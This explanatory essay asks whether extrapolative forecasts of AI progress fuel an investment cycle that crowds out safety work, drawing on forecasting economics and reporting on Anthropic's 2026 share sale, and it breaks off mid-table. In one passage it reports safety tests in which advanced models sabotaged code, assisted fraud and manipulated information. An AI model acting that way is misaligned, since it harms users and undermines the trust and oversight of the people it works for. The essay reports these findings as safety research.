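# Whether extrapolative forecasts of AI progress drive investment cycles that crowd out safety work

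## The argument in four premises, and the boom it is about

An extrapolative forecast projects a recent rate of change forward. Many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) work this way, including forecasts of test scores, the length of tasks a system can finish and AI companies' revenue. Such forecasts have accompanied one of the largest investment booms in modern history. Some people argue that this leads to a harmful cycle in which optimistic projections attract investment, the investment exceeds what AI can earn back, the boom collapses, and AI safety work loses researchers, computing power, funding and attention along the way. Others believe nearly the reverse, that the trends are real and the boom pays for safety work that would not otherwise exist.

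The argument against the boom has four premises, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Forecasts of AI progress project recent trends further than the evidence supports.
2. Those forecasts raise investment, company budgets and hiring.
3. The investment overshoots what later returns support, and then reverses.
4. The boom leaves safety work with fewer resources than it would otherwise have.

The premises about forecasts, spending and reversal together describe an investment cycle caused by a mistaken belief. The premise about safety is that the boom crowds out safety work, meaning that growth in one activity reduces the resources for another. Assessing this means comparing existing safety work with what would have existed without the boom, which nobody can observe directly.

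### Which premises can stand alone

Safety work could lose out even if AI improves as fast as forecast and customers pay enough for it to justify the boom. A company with very profitable uses for researchers and chips can outbid a safety team for both, and better forecasting would not prevent that.

Suppose the forecasts are badly wrong and investors lose most of their money. Some of that money will already have paid for safety researchers' salaries and computing, and their published results outlast the company that funded them. A boom based on wrong forecasts could therefore leave safety work better off than no boom, at least until the money stops.

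The reversal is a separate premise too, because investors can lose heavily on a technology that does everything its enthusiasts expected. The usual precedent is the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. An essay on the economics of AI in the news site Observer recounts that many companies built internet infrastructure that proved valuable, but a good number of the businesses failed. Someone could likewise predict the abilities of AI models correctly for years and still lose money on them, if competition drives prices down faster than use grows. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, citing data from the investment research firm Morningstar, that the price of AI text processing has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, expects that even another 90 per cent cut would not shrink total spending so long as usage keeps growing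 at its current pace, a condition that is itself an extrapolation.

An overconfident forecast can also have no effect on spending. If companies would have built the same data centres anyway, out of fear of their competitors, then the forecasts did not cause the decision to build. The premise about spending connects the error in the forecasts to the later steps of the argument. Without it, the complaints about forecasting and safety are separate.

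### Who spends the money, and on what

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. They sell access to those models, and computing power is a very large part of their costs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, equal to 55 per cent of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

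Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, that run very large cloud data centres. They use the capacity for their own products, and several also rent it to developers. Investors (shareholders and lenders) supply the money that developers and hyperscalers need beyond what they earn from customers, in return for interest or a share of later profits. These roles overlap. Alphabet owns the developer Google DeepMind, and Google and Amazon are shareholders in Anthropic, supply it and resell its models.

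Most of the money goes on capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, which here are mainly data centres, chips and power supply. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) uses company guidance to calculate a 2026 total of $720–740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. He counts over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. His totals include non-AI projects, so they somewhat overstate the AI boom at those four firms, and they exclude all other companies.

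Companies and journalists most often quote revenue as a run rate, which is a company's current revenue scaled up to a year. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October 2026, or $6.75 billion a month. Yet its revenue over the twelve months to the end of September was about $35 billion, according to the prospectus (the document a firm must publish before it sells shares to the public) cited in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Both numbers can be right, because a fast-growing company earns far more in its latest month than in an average month of the past year. But Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cautions that a run rate is not a standard accounting measure and that companies define it differently. A run rate is also a small extrapolation,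 and Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* notes that it can make growth look stronger than it is when it is based on a seasonally strong period.

Forecasts matter so much here because developers have to book much of their computing capacity years in advance, before they know how much customers will use. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about eleven years of revenue at the October run rate. The comparison makes the burden look more immediate than it is, because only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and some payments run as late as 2045. Still, signing contracts of that length requires a view of demand in the 2030s, and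 the data on demand for these products go back only a few years.

It is less clear now than it was in the summer whether investors still share that view. Debt now finances more of the building. Shares in Nvidia, the largest American chipmaker, fell 47.5 per cent between 6 October and 20 November 2026 (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

### What counts as a forecast of AI progress

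People use the phrase "extrapolative forecast" for at least four different things. One is a benchmark trend, a line through the scores of successive models on a fixed test. If the best score had risen from 20 to 45 to 70 per cent in successive years, a forecaster might expect a score close to 100 per cent a year later.

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Forecasters estimate how long the horizon takes to double and assume it will keep doubling at that rate. For example, a hypothetical horizon of eight hours that doubled every six months would pass a forty-hour working week after about fourteen months.

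An arrival date is a forecast of the year by which AI will cross a named threshold. One example is "an even chance by 2035 that AI can do any desk job". The forecaster may extend a trend or simply use judgement, and the wording of the threshold can change the date by decades.

Revenue projections are the forecasts closest to investors' decisions. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's listing, expected the company's revenue to grow from $4.6 billion in 2025 to about $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and more than $600 billion in 2030. The projection is steep, but it assumes that growth slows sharply after 2026. Revenue would grow about elevenfold that year, and another year at that pace would bring it to nearly $590 billion in 2027, more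 than four times Goldman's number. Even a forecast that assumes a sharp slowdown can turn out far too high. The bank also had a commercial interest in the share sale, which is a reason to discount its optimism but doesn't show that the number is wrong.

A valuation implies a revenue projection even when nobody writes it down. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. PitchBook, which supplies data on private companies, calculated that justifying this valuation would take revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with 40 to 50 per cent of it left after the direct costs of providing the service. PitchBook thought the available data on computing costs supported that margin, but said no disclosure could confirm the revenue.

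Companies also show forecasts to investors. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic's prospectus cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative global economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and describes the estimate as probably too low. This shows that an AI developer considers such forecasts worth presenting to buyers of its shares, but not that the buyers paid more because of them, which the premise about spending requires.

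These kinds of forecast can fail separately. A benchmark score or a time horizon describes what a model can do under test conditions. Projecting revenue from it requires further assumptions about how many firms will adopt the model, what they will pay and how many competitors will offer the same thing. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the technical trend continues as forecast.

### What safety work includes

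Safety work is research, evaluation and governance meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The harms Anthropic describes to investors include cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons and damage by highly autonomous models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* mentions an example of safety research, controlled tests in which Anthropic found advanced models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and manipulating information. Evaluation means checking a particular system for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Anthropic, for instance, has agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who do this checking from within the company. Governance includes the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)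 describes as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake and the power to elect a majority of the board.

What counts as safety work is debatable. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body. Filters that stop a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon prevent serious harm, but they are also part of a product that no large customer would buy without them. If such safeguards count, safety work grows almost automatically with sales, and the boom appears to support it. Research on problems that no customer is yet paying to solve could follow a quite different trend, so the premise about safety might be true only if the count is restricted to that research.

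### The camps

The people who disagree about all this mostly disagree about different premises.

Some see extrapolation and a bubble. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, gives Anthropic no chance of meeting its projections, and the research firm New Constructs called the company's share sale "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility". Others, including Mowshowitz, see a real trend. He disagrees with Marcus, considers the same projections modest in many ways, and offers to bet on them.

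Some commentators attribute the boom to something other than forecasts. Todd Schoenberger, chief investment officer at CrossCheck Management, points to rivalry. In CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*, he says companies seem to be trying to "one-up each other" on spending. Derek Halpenny, head of global markets research at the bank MUFG, stresses credit. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), he says financing structures are driving the expansion and higher interest rates are undermining confidence in those structures.

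Finally, some people think the boom funds safety, because a developer with customers can pay for safety research with its own money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to this view when he presents his company as proof "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares eventually, but the pledges are not binding and do not commit the money to safety.

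A person can belong to several camps at once, since a trend may be real while rivalry pushes spending beyond what the trend supports. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow the improvement of their models, and two months later his company, Anthropic, was selling shares to help pay for more computing power. Anthropic also tells investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors, and that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety work. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how large the conflict between safety and growth is. They do show that a developer which says it can achieve both still considers the conflict a risk worth disclosing.

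## What extrapolation is, and when it is a mistake

A claim that a forecast projects a trend too far needs a standard for how far the evidence supports projecting it. Economists usually take their standard from the theory of rational expectations, in which forecasters make the best possible use of everything they know. These forecasters' predictions are often wrong, because news arrives later, but they are right on average. *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2022) explains that, as a result, nobody could predict the forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast) from what the forecaster knew at the time.

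Extrapolation is a mistake only in some circumstances. It is sensible to expect a ten-year-old who grew six centimetres last year to grow about six more this year, but not to expect the same of her at thirty, when she will have stopped growing.

### Ways to make a forecast

Suppose a series has been at its normal level, 0, for years and unexpectedly jumps to 10 this year. Next year's value will be ρ times this year's value plus random noise, where ρ (rho) is the persistence of the series, the share of a change that remains the next year. If ρ = 0.8, the rational forecast for next year is 8.

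A forecaster with adaptive expectations corrects her old forecast by a fixed fraction of the latest error. If the fraction is one half, and she forecast 0 when the outcome was 10, her next forecast is 5. Economists relied on this rule until rational expectations theory replaced it, and Bordalo and colleagues describe why economists abandoned it. When a central bank credibly announces that it will end inflation, sensible people lower their inflation forecasts at once, but an adaptive forecaster waits until inflation has slowed.

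Simple extrapolation takes the latest change and adds it again, which gives 20. Forecasters of AI often carry forward a growth rate instead of an absolute change. For example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons of ten GPT models, using data from February 2019 to November 2025, and extends the line to the end of 2030. A straight line through logarithms means constant percentage growth.

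Under diagnostic expectations, people understand roughly how the series behaves but overestimate the probability of outcomes that recent news has made more likely. Their forecast here might be 12, calculated with the formula below.

Bayesian inference suits a forecaster who doesn't know what kind of series she is looking at. She starts with a prior, the probability she gives each possibility before seeing the data, and revises it by a fixed rule as data arrive. Suppose she gives probability *p* to the jump being the start of a steady climb of 10 a year, and otherwise expects it to fade.

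| Method | Rule | Forecast if ρ = 0.8 | Forecast if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational forecast, ρ known | ρ times the latest value | 8 | 0 |
| Adaptive expectations | old forecast plus half the latest error | 5 | 5 |
| Simple extrapolation | latest value plus latest change | 20 | 20 |
| Diagnostic expectations (θ = 0.5) | rational forecast plus half its latest change | 12 | 0 |
| Bayesian inference | average of a climb and a fading jump | 8 + 12*p* | 20*p* |

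If the Bayesian forecaster gives the steady climb a probability of one third, she forecasts 12 when ρ = 0.8, the same as the diagnostic forecaster, although she has exaggerated nothing. Much of the dispute about extrapolation arises because the two methods can produce the same forecast.

### The diagnostic formula

Diagnostic expectations grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge how common a trait is in a group by how distinctive it is of that group. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2017), Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer illustrate this with hair colour. About 10 per cent of Irish people have red hair, against 1 per cent of people worldwide. Half of Irish people have dark hair, but dark hair is more common elsewhere. Because red hair is distinctive of the Irish, red-haired examples come to mind easily, and people overestimate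 how many Irish people have red hair.

In the model, a person multiplies each true probability by that ratio raised to the power θ, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When θ is zero, the person's guesses are correct. When θ is 0.5, the person guesses that 23 per cent of Irish people have red hair and 28 per cent have dark hair, while the true shares are 10 and 50 per cent.

For a forecast, the comparison is between what the forecaster knows now and what she knew before the latest news. When the random noise follows a bell curve, the same reasoning produces a short formula:

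diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − previous rational forecast of the same outcome)

In the example, the jump of 10 raises the rational forecast of next year's value from 0 to 0.8 × 10 = 8. A forecaster with θ = 0.5 adds half of that change, or 4, and predicts 12. Next year's value will be 8 on average, so the average forecast error is −4. A surprise of −10 produces a forecast of −12 and an average error of +4. Revising a forecast by more than the news warrants is called overreaction, and it makes later errors predictably opposite in sign to the surprise. Estimates from surveys put the typical reaction at about twice the rational one, or θ = 1, which would make the forecast after the jump 16.

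This kind of optimism fades even without bad news. Just after the jump, the rational forecast for the year after next is 6.4 and the diagnostic forecast is 9.6. Suppose next year's value is exactly 8, as a rational forecaster expected. The diagnostic forecaster then has no new surprise to exaggerate, so the diagnostic forecast for the following year falls by a third, from 9.6 to 6.4.

The formula also separates diagnostic expectations from mechanical rules. If ρ is zero, this year's jump doesn't help predict next year, so a diagnostic forecaster has no real signal to exaggerate and doesn't overreact. The adaptive forecaster and the simple extrapolator respond exactly as before. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) calls the real signal behind an exaggeration the "kernel of truth" in people's mistakes. When a young company's earnings grow quickly,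 it really is more likely to be the next Google, but such companies remain rare and analysts overestimate the chance.

Good news also makes bad outcomes harder to imagine, which matters more to lenders than to shareholders. A small error in the central forecast can hide most of the risk. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of an investor whose central forecast is too high by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely outcomes vary. She puts the probability of an outcome two or more standard deviations below the true average at 0.14 per cent, when it is really 2.3 per cent. Someone lending money to build a data centre gains nothing extra if AI does brilliantly, so they should be thinking mostly about the bad outcomes that such a forecast neglects.

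### Other reasons a forecast can be too high

General optimism is a different bias from overreaction. A generally optimistic forecaster is too high after good and bad news alike, whereas one who overreacts is too high after good news and too low after bad news, so the errors average out to zero. Stock analysts seem to have both biases, since Bordalo and colleagues cite several studies that found them too optimistic on average. AI has had several years of mostly good news, so a record of forecasts that were too high would fit either bias.

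Hype concerns how people talk. A journalist can hype a cautious forecast, and an investor can extrapolate wildly without telling anyone.

Strategic exaggeration is a gap between what a forecaster says and what she believes. Goldman Sachs had a motive for it when it projected Anthropic's revenue. Bordalo and colleagues faced a similar problem because they used forecasts from a survey that names its participants, who might have been trying to impress people. They noted that an anonymous survey gave very similar numbers. Most public forecasts of AI revenue come from people with a stake in the answer, so these forecasts need a similar check before anyone treats them as beliefs.

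In a price bubble, an asset costs far more than its later earnings justify. Overreaction can create one. In Bordalo and colleagues' account, a real improvement such as a new technology raises an asset's value, and expectations then rise more than the improvement justifies. But a buyer can also pay a price she thinks is far too high because she plans to sell next month. Investors can also extrapolate different trends. An investor who expects Nvidia's shares to keep rising because they have been rising may have no opinion about how fast AI models are improving.

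### Trends that continue and trends that flatten

Some exponential trends continue. If a quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16, a forecaster who extrapolated the growth rate would have correctly predicted 16. One who projected the last absolute change would have predicted 12, and an adaptive forecaster would have fallen further behind every year. In the diagnostic model, people overreact to news, so a doubling that everyone expected causes no overreaction, but progress that beats the expected trend does.

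The time horizons of AI models have behaved like this so far. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has plotted them against models' release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them from results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. Their estimates improve on METR's but do not challenge the exponential rise, which continues to the plot's last point, in May 2026. However, they find that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone could therefore extrapolate the time horizon correctly and still misjudge how much better the models had become.

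Whether an extrapolation was a mistake depends on the evidence available when the forecaster made it, since even a careful forecast can fail and a guess can come true by luck. Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The early part of this curve is almost exactly exponential, so early data give little indication of whether or when growth will level off. The numbers below are for pure doubling and for an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 and an inflection point, where it is steepest, in year 10.

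| Year | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 11.1 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 12 | 80 | 400 |

In year 5 the two differ by 3 per cent, which is well within ordinary measurement error. A forecast for year 7 would be nearly right on either assumption. A forecast for year 12 could be five times too high, and no analysis of the first five years of data would reveal the error.

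Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a flattening curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found that its inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was less than a tenth of that of METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. They fitted their curve to the time horizons themselves, while METR fitted the logarithms, so measuring error on the horizons favours their curve. Both groups also tested their curves on the data they had used to fit them.

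Later progress is evidence against that first curve. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here was June 2025, so time horizons could at most have doubled from the curve's level that month. At the pace METR first reported, a doubling every seven months, they would have passed that ceiling in January 2026, and they kept rising until at least May.

Ge and colleagues also offer a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the more recent practice of training models to work through problems in steps. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so measurements that end in May cannot test it. They also prove that a chain of multiplied S-curves can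 keep growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point. An exponential trend in AI may therefore be a series of separate breakthroughs, each sustaining growth as gains from the previous one run out. Extending the trend by a year means assuming that present methods can still produce gains, while extending it to 2030 probably means betting on a breakthrough nobody has made yet. That may be a good bet, given how often breakthroughs have come, but a close fit to past data adds little support for it.

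### Two investors with the same data

Two investors, Ana and Ben, are considering a hypothetical technology whose performance has doubled every year for five years. They agree that such a trend is either durable, with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, or fragile, with a 70 per cent chance. Before seeing any data, Ana thought the two kinds equally likely, while Ben gave the trend a 10 per cent chance of being durable.

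Five years of doubling are 4.6 times as likely under a durable trend as under a fragile one, so both investors should multiply their odds that the trend is durable by 4.6. Ana is now 82 per cent sure that it is durable, and Ben is 34 per cent sure. She puts the chance of five more years of doubling at 67 per cent, and he puts it at 37 per cent. That difference is easily enough for Ana to finance a data centre and Ben to refuse.

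Neither Ana nor Ben has reasoned badly, even though Ana will look naive if the trend stops next year and Ben will look as if he ignored the evidence if it continues. We can still criticise their starting points, for instance by checking how long comparable trends in other technologies have lasted. We can also check how they revise their estimates when new evidence arrives. A sixth year of doubling should raise Ana's estimate from 82 to 86 per cent. If she raises it to 99, she has overreacted, whatever the trend does afterwards.

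Disagreements like this seem to be common. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) cites earlier research which found that professional forecasters disagree most about the distant future, and that the disagreement persists. That research attributed the disagreement to different prior beliefs rather than different information.

### The learning objection

Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson use the same idea to challenge the usual evidence that forecasters are irrational. Predictable errors are evidence of irrationality only if the forecaster knew how the world worked and didn't use that knowledge. Nobody knows this, so forecasters have to learn it from data, and while they are learning, even perfect reasoners make errors that follow a pattern visible in hindsight.

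Their main example is the interest rate on short-term American government debt, which they treat as the sum of a permanent part that drifts and a temporary part that fades. Forecasters see only the total and don't know how quickly the temporary part fades or how much of each shock is permanent. They start in 1951 with a range of prior beliefs and update them every quarter by Bayes's rule. The resulting forecasts show the same patterns of error that economists had found in professional forecasts and often attributed to irrationality.

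To see why, Farmer and colleagues simulated 500 histories of 275 quarters each, using true values they knew. The simulated forecasters reasoned correctly from their priors. When those priors centred on the true values, the forecasters' errors showed no pattern. When the priors understated the persistence of interest rates, the forecasters underreacted. When the priors overstated persistence, the forecasters appeared to overreact, and for every point they raised a forecast, the outcome fell short of it by about half a point on average.

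Learning about the long run is extremely slow. In the simulations with priors that were too low, the forecasters were still far from the truth after almost 70 years. A series that looks more persistent than expected could have a temporary part that fades slowly or a larger permanent part, and it is hard to tell which from quarterly data. The forecasters could not have corrected themselves by studying their past errors, because they were already making the best use of the data. In slides on the same work, Farmer and colleagues quote the economist Anna Cieslak, who points out that errors that are predictable in hindsight need not be obvious mistakes that anyone could have fixed in real time.

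This objection applies to AI because METR's series of time horizons begins in 2019, so investors have only a few years of data from which to judge whether growth will last for decades. If they started out too confident that exponential trends would continue, they could stay wrong for the whole boom even while reasoning correctly from the data. Their losses would be just as large as if they had reasoned badly, but telling them to think more carefully would not prevent those losses.

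Bordalo and colleagues reply first that people who are learning should react less to each piece of news as they accumulate knowledge, yet surveys show recent news continuing to have too much influence. This isn't decisive, because if people learned as slowly as in the simulations, their reactions would barely weaken over the period most surveys cover. Their second reply is better. People overreact when forecasting many different quantities, over different periods. Learning could explain each case, but only if people happened to start with a different and suitably wrong prior every time, whereas a single tendency to exaggerate news would explain them all.

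Experiments help here because the researcher controls how the series behaves. Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018), in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, asked people to forecast a simple, stable series and found that they extrapolated strongly and showed little sign of learning. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, found that participants overreacted to the latest observation, especially when the series was less persistent. The learning objection does not easily explain this result, since Farmer and colleagues themselves say that people should learn quickly about a series whose changes soon fade.

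It also fits poorly with the diagnostic formula. With a fixed θ, the formula predicts that people exaggerate the rational revision by the same proportion whatever the persistence, and so by a smaller absolute amount when persistence is low. In an earlier draft, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021) concluded that the commonly used models of expectations do not easily account for their results. Overreaction could also come from overconfidence in one's own information or from mistaken beliefs about persistence. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) designed an experiment to compare these explanations with diagnostic expectations in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*. The evidence that people overreact is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation.

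The two sides also disagree less than they first appear to. Farmer and colleagues try to explain how average forecasts behave, and they accept that adding diagnostic expectations to their model could explain why individuals overreact. The better of the two replies is much weaker when applied to AI, though, because it relies on the same error appearing across many unrelated quantities. The AI boom is one episode, and a single shared, mistaken prior would be enough to explain it.

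## How economists test for extrapolation

To test for extrapolation, an economist needs a forecast, the later outcome, and some information the forecaster had at the time. If that information predicts the forecast error, either she used it badly or, as Farmer and colleagues object, she was still learning how the series behaves. The main tests differ in which information they use.

### Expected returns and past returns

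One approach is to ask investors how they expect shares to perform, then compare their answers with how shares performed just before and after the survey. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) uses six American surveys covering different parts of 1963 to 2011. Respondents included private investors, consumers, writers of investment newsletters and the finance chiefs of large companies. Gallup, for example, asked investors how optimistic they were about the next twelve months, and Greenwood and Shleifer subtracted the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists.

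They then checked how well the market's return over the previous twelve months explained the answers. In the Gallup data, an extra 10 percentage points of past return raised the balance of optimists by about 9 points, and past returns accounted for 61 per cent of the variation. Converted into an expected return, the Gallup answers were lowest in February 2009, at 3.9 per cent, near the bottom of the financial crisis, and highest in January 2000, at 14.3 per cent, two months before the dot-com boom peaked. Past returns accounted for only 13 per cent of the variation in the finance chiefs' answers, and for almost none in a survey of individual investors that the economist Robert Shiller started.

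The evidence that investors extrapolated past returns is stronger than the evidence that they were wrong to do so. Extrapolation is a mistake only if later returns fall short of expectations. High expectations preceded lower returns in all six surveys, but the relationship was statistically clear in only two, one of which had just 22 observations.

Some economists distrust surveys of beliefs. Owen Lamont called such data "just one rung up in the quality ladder above anecdotes". Greenwood and Shleifer reply that investors act on the beliefs they report. The Gallup balance correlated at 0.69 with flows into share funds. It also correlated at 0.77 with the expectations of finance chiefs, who presumably understand market returns.

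This test catches people who extrapolate share prices. Testing the premise about forecasts requires forecasts of progress, revenue or profit.

### Errors and revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed what has become the standard test. The researcher takes two forecasts of the same outcome, made at different times, and fits a straight line to many such pairs:

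forecast error = *a* + *b* × forecast revision + noise

The slope *b* shows whether forecasters revise by the right amount. The previous section's example, with ρ = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, shows what the diagnostic model predicts for *b*. A surprise of 10 led to a forecast of 12 and an average outcome of 8, so a revision of +12 came with an average error of −4. A year later, the forecaster cut her other forecast from 9.6 to 6.4, a revision of −3.2. The new forecast was right on average, so the average error was 0.

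Every surprise produces both kinds of revision, and negative surprises produce their mirror images. The slope is the sum of the revisions multiplied by their errors, divided by the sum of the squared revisions:

*b* = (12 × −4 + −3.2 × 0) / (12² + 3.2²) = −48 / 154.2 ≈ −0.31

For any θ and ρ, the same reasoning gives *b* = −θ(1 + θ) / [(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²]. A slope of −0.31 means that when a forecaster raises her forecast by 10, the outcome falls short of the new forecast by about 3 on average.

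A positive slope means forecasters revise too little. If the forecaster had raised her forecast only from 0 to 4, the outcome of 8 would have exceeded it by 4, and the slope would be +1.

A slope of zero means that revisions don't predict errors, as rational expectations require. The forecasts can still be too optimistic in general, because that bias appears in *a* and not in the slope. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2025) reports that from 1986 to 2019, stock analysts forecast earnings of $1.44 a share on average for the coming year, and companies earned $1.22.

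### Individuals and averages

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the test to 22 series of forecasts from two American surveys, each with about 40 participants at a time. The participants forecast output, unemployment, house building, interest rates and similar quantities, generally about a year ahead. Individual forecasters mostly overreacted, while the consensus (the average of their forecasts) mostly underreacted.

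Both results can be true of the same people. Suppose news arrives that should raise everyone's forecast from 0 to 8. Half the forecasters notice it, overreact, and raise their forecasts to 12. The other half miss it and stay at 0. The consensus rises only to 6 and the outcome is 2 higher, so the slope for the consensus is 2/6, or one third. But everyone who revised went 4 too high, so the slope across individuals is minus one third. In the model that Bordalo and colleagues use, every forecaster receives a different noisy signal. Each overreacts to her own signal but cannot react to anyone else's, so the average can still move too little.

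Many published forecasts about AI are averages, such as analysts' consensus revenue estimates. A positive slope in such a series would not show that the individual forecasters were cautious.

The average θ in the study was about 0.5, below the value of roughly 1 that other surveys have suggested. Overreaction was weaker for more persistent series, and individual forecasts of short-term interest rates underreacted. In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Jeff Fuhrer examined individual answers to one of the same surveys and two others, and concluded that people significantly underreact to new information. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Fuhrer emphasises that forecasters who differ from the consensus later move back towards it, so his evidence concerns what predicts revisions, whereas the study tested whether revisions predict forecast errors.

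### How far ahead people forecast

Much of the conflicting evidence makes more sense when we separate forecasts for next year from those for the distant future. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, used average forecasts of growth, inflation, consumption and investment in 89 countries, some going back to 1989. These forecasts underreacted up to a year ahead and overreacted from two years onwards. The overreaction was more than twice as large six to ten years ahead as it was five years ahead.

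Halperin and Mazlish also show that a long run of data can contain very little evidence. For most of 1981 to 2019, forecasters expected American short-term interest rates to rise, and the rates mostly fell. These more than 150 quarters of similar errors may reflect a single mistake about the normal level of interest rates. Halperin and Mazlish therefore measure each forecast against what had been usual for that country and horizon up to that date, which removes a constant mistake. They also use data from 89 countries, so the result doesn't depend on one country's history.

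*Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the AI boom. It covers stock analysts' forecasts of earnings per share and capital expenditure for 2007 to 2025. To compare the two fairly, it includes only analysts who forecast both for the same company on the same day. For example, an analyst might forecast a company's 2016 capital expenditure in March 2015, then revise the forecast in March 2016 after seeing the 2015 accounts.

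Across 16,687 such cases, the slope was +0.058 for earnings and −0.072 for capital expenditure. The same people were too cautious about one quantity and too excitable about the other. The effect on spending forecasts is small, because an analyst who raised hers by $100 million was about $7 million too high as a result, and revisions explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in errors. It becomes much larger for consensus forecasts of the more distant future, which Banerjee and colleagues estimated from a larger sample:

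| Forecast | Slope, one to two years ahead | Slope, three or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, individual analysts | +0.042 | −0.110 |
| Earnings, consensus | +0.028 | −0.294 |
| Capital expenditure, individual analysts | −0.069 | −0.105 |
| Capital expenditure, consensus | −0.087 | −0.329 |

Analysts may not publish what they believe. They might stay close to their colleagues' forecasts to be safe, or depart from them to attract attention. Banerjee and colleagues model what rational analysts would do in each case. Analysts who want to conform underreact. Wanting to stand out makes individual analysts overreact, but the average of their forecasts still underreacts. Neither motive explains a consensus that overreacts, so the negative consensus slopes probably reflect beliefs. The model leaves out other motives, though, such as pleasing a company that is about to choose a bank for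 its share sale.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute this overreaction to wishful thinking. They argue that analysts enjoy believing their information is good, and indulge the belief when mistakes do them little harm. Investors watch earnings closely, but hardly anyone judges an analyst by her forecasts of capital expenditure. In support, the researchers find that analysts who had followed a company for longer overreacted more when forecasting its spending, with a slope of about −0.08, against −0.04 for newcomers. If people overreacted only because they were still learning, experienced analysts should have overreacted less.

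These results show how well analysts predict spending, but analysts can predict it perfectly even when companies build far too much. To test for overinvestment, a researcher would need forecasts of what the investment will earn.

### Software that fails the test

Good statistical practice can also produce a slope that looks like bias. When data are scarce and noisy, a careful forecaster shrinks her estimates towards zero. If past data suggest that each point of news should move her forecast by 0.8, she might use 0.6, accepting a small bias in return for a lower risk of a large mistake. Frank and colleagues tested three machine-learning methods that do this, using nearly 100,000 annual earnings figures for the one-year test:

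| Forecaster | Slope, one year ahead | Slope, two years ahead | Average squared error, two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
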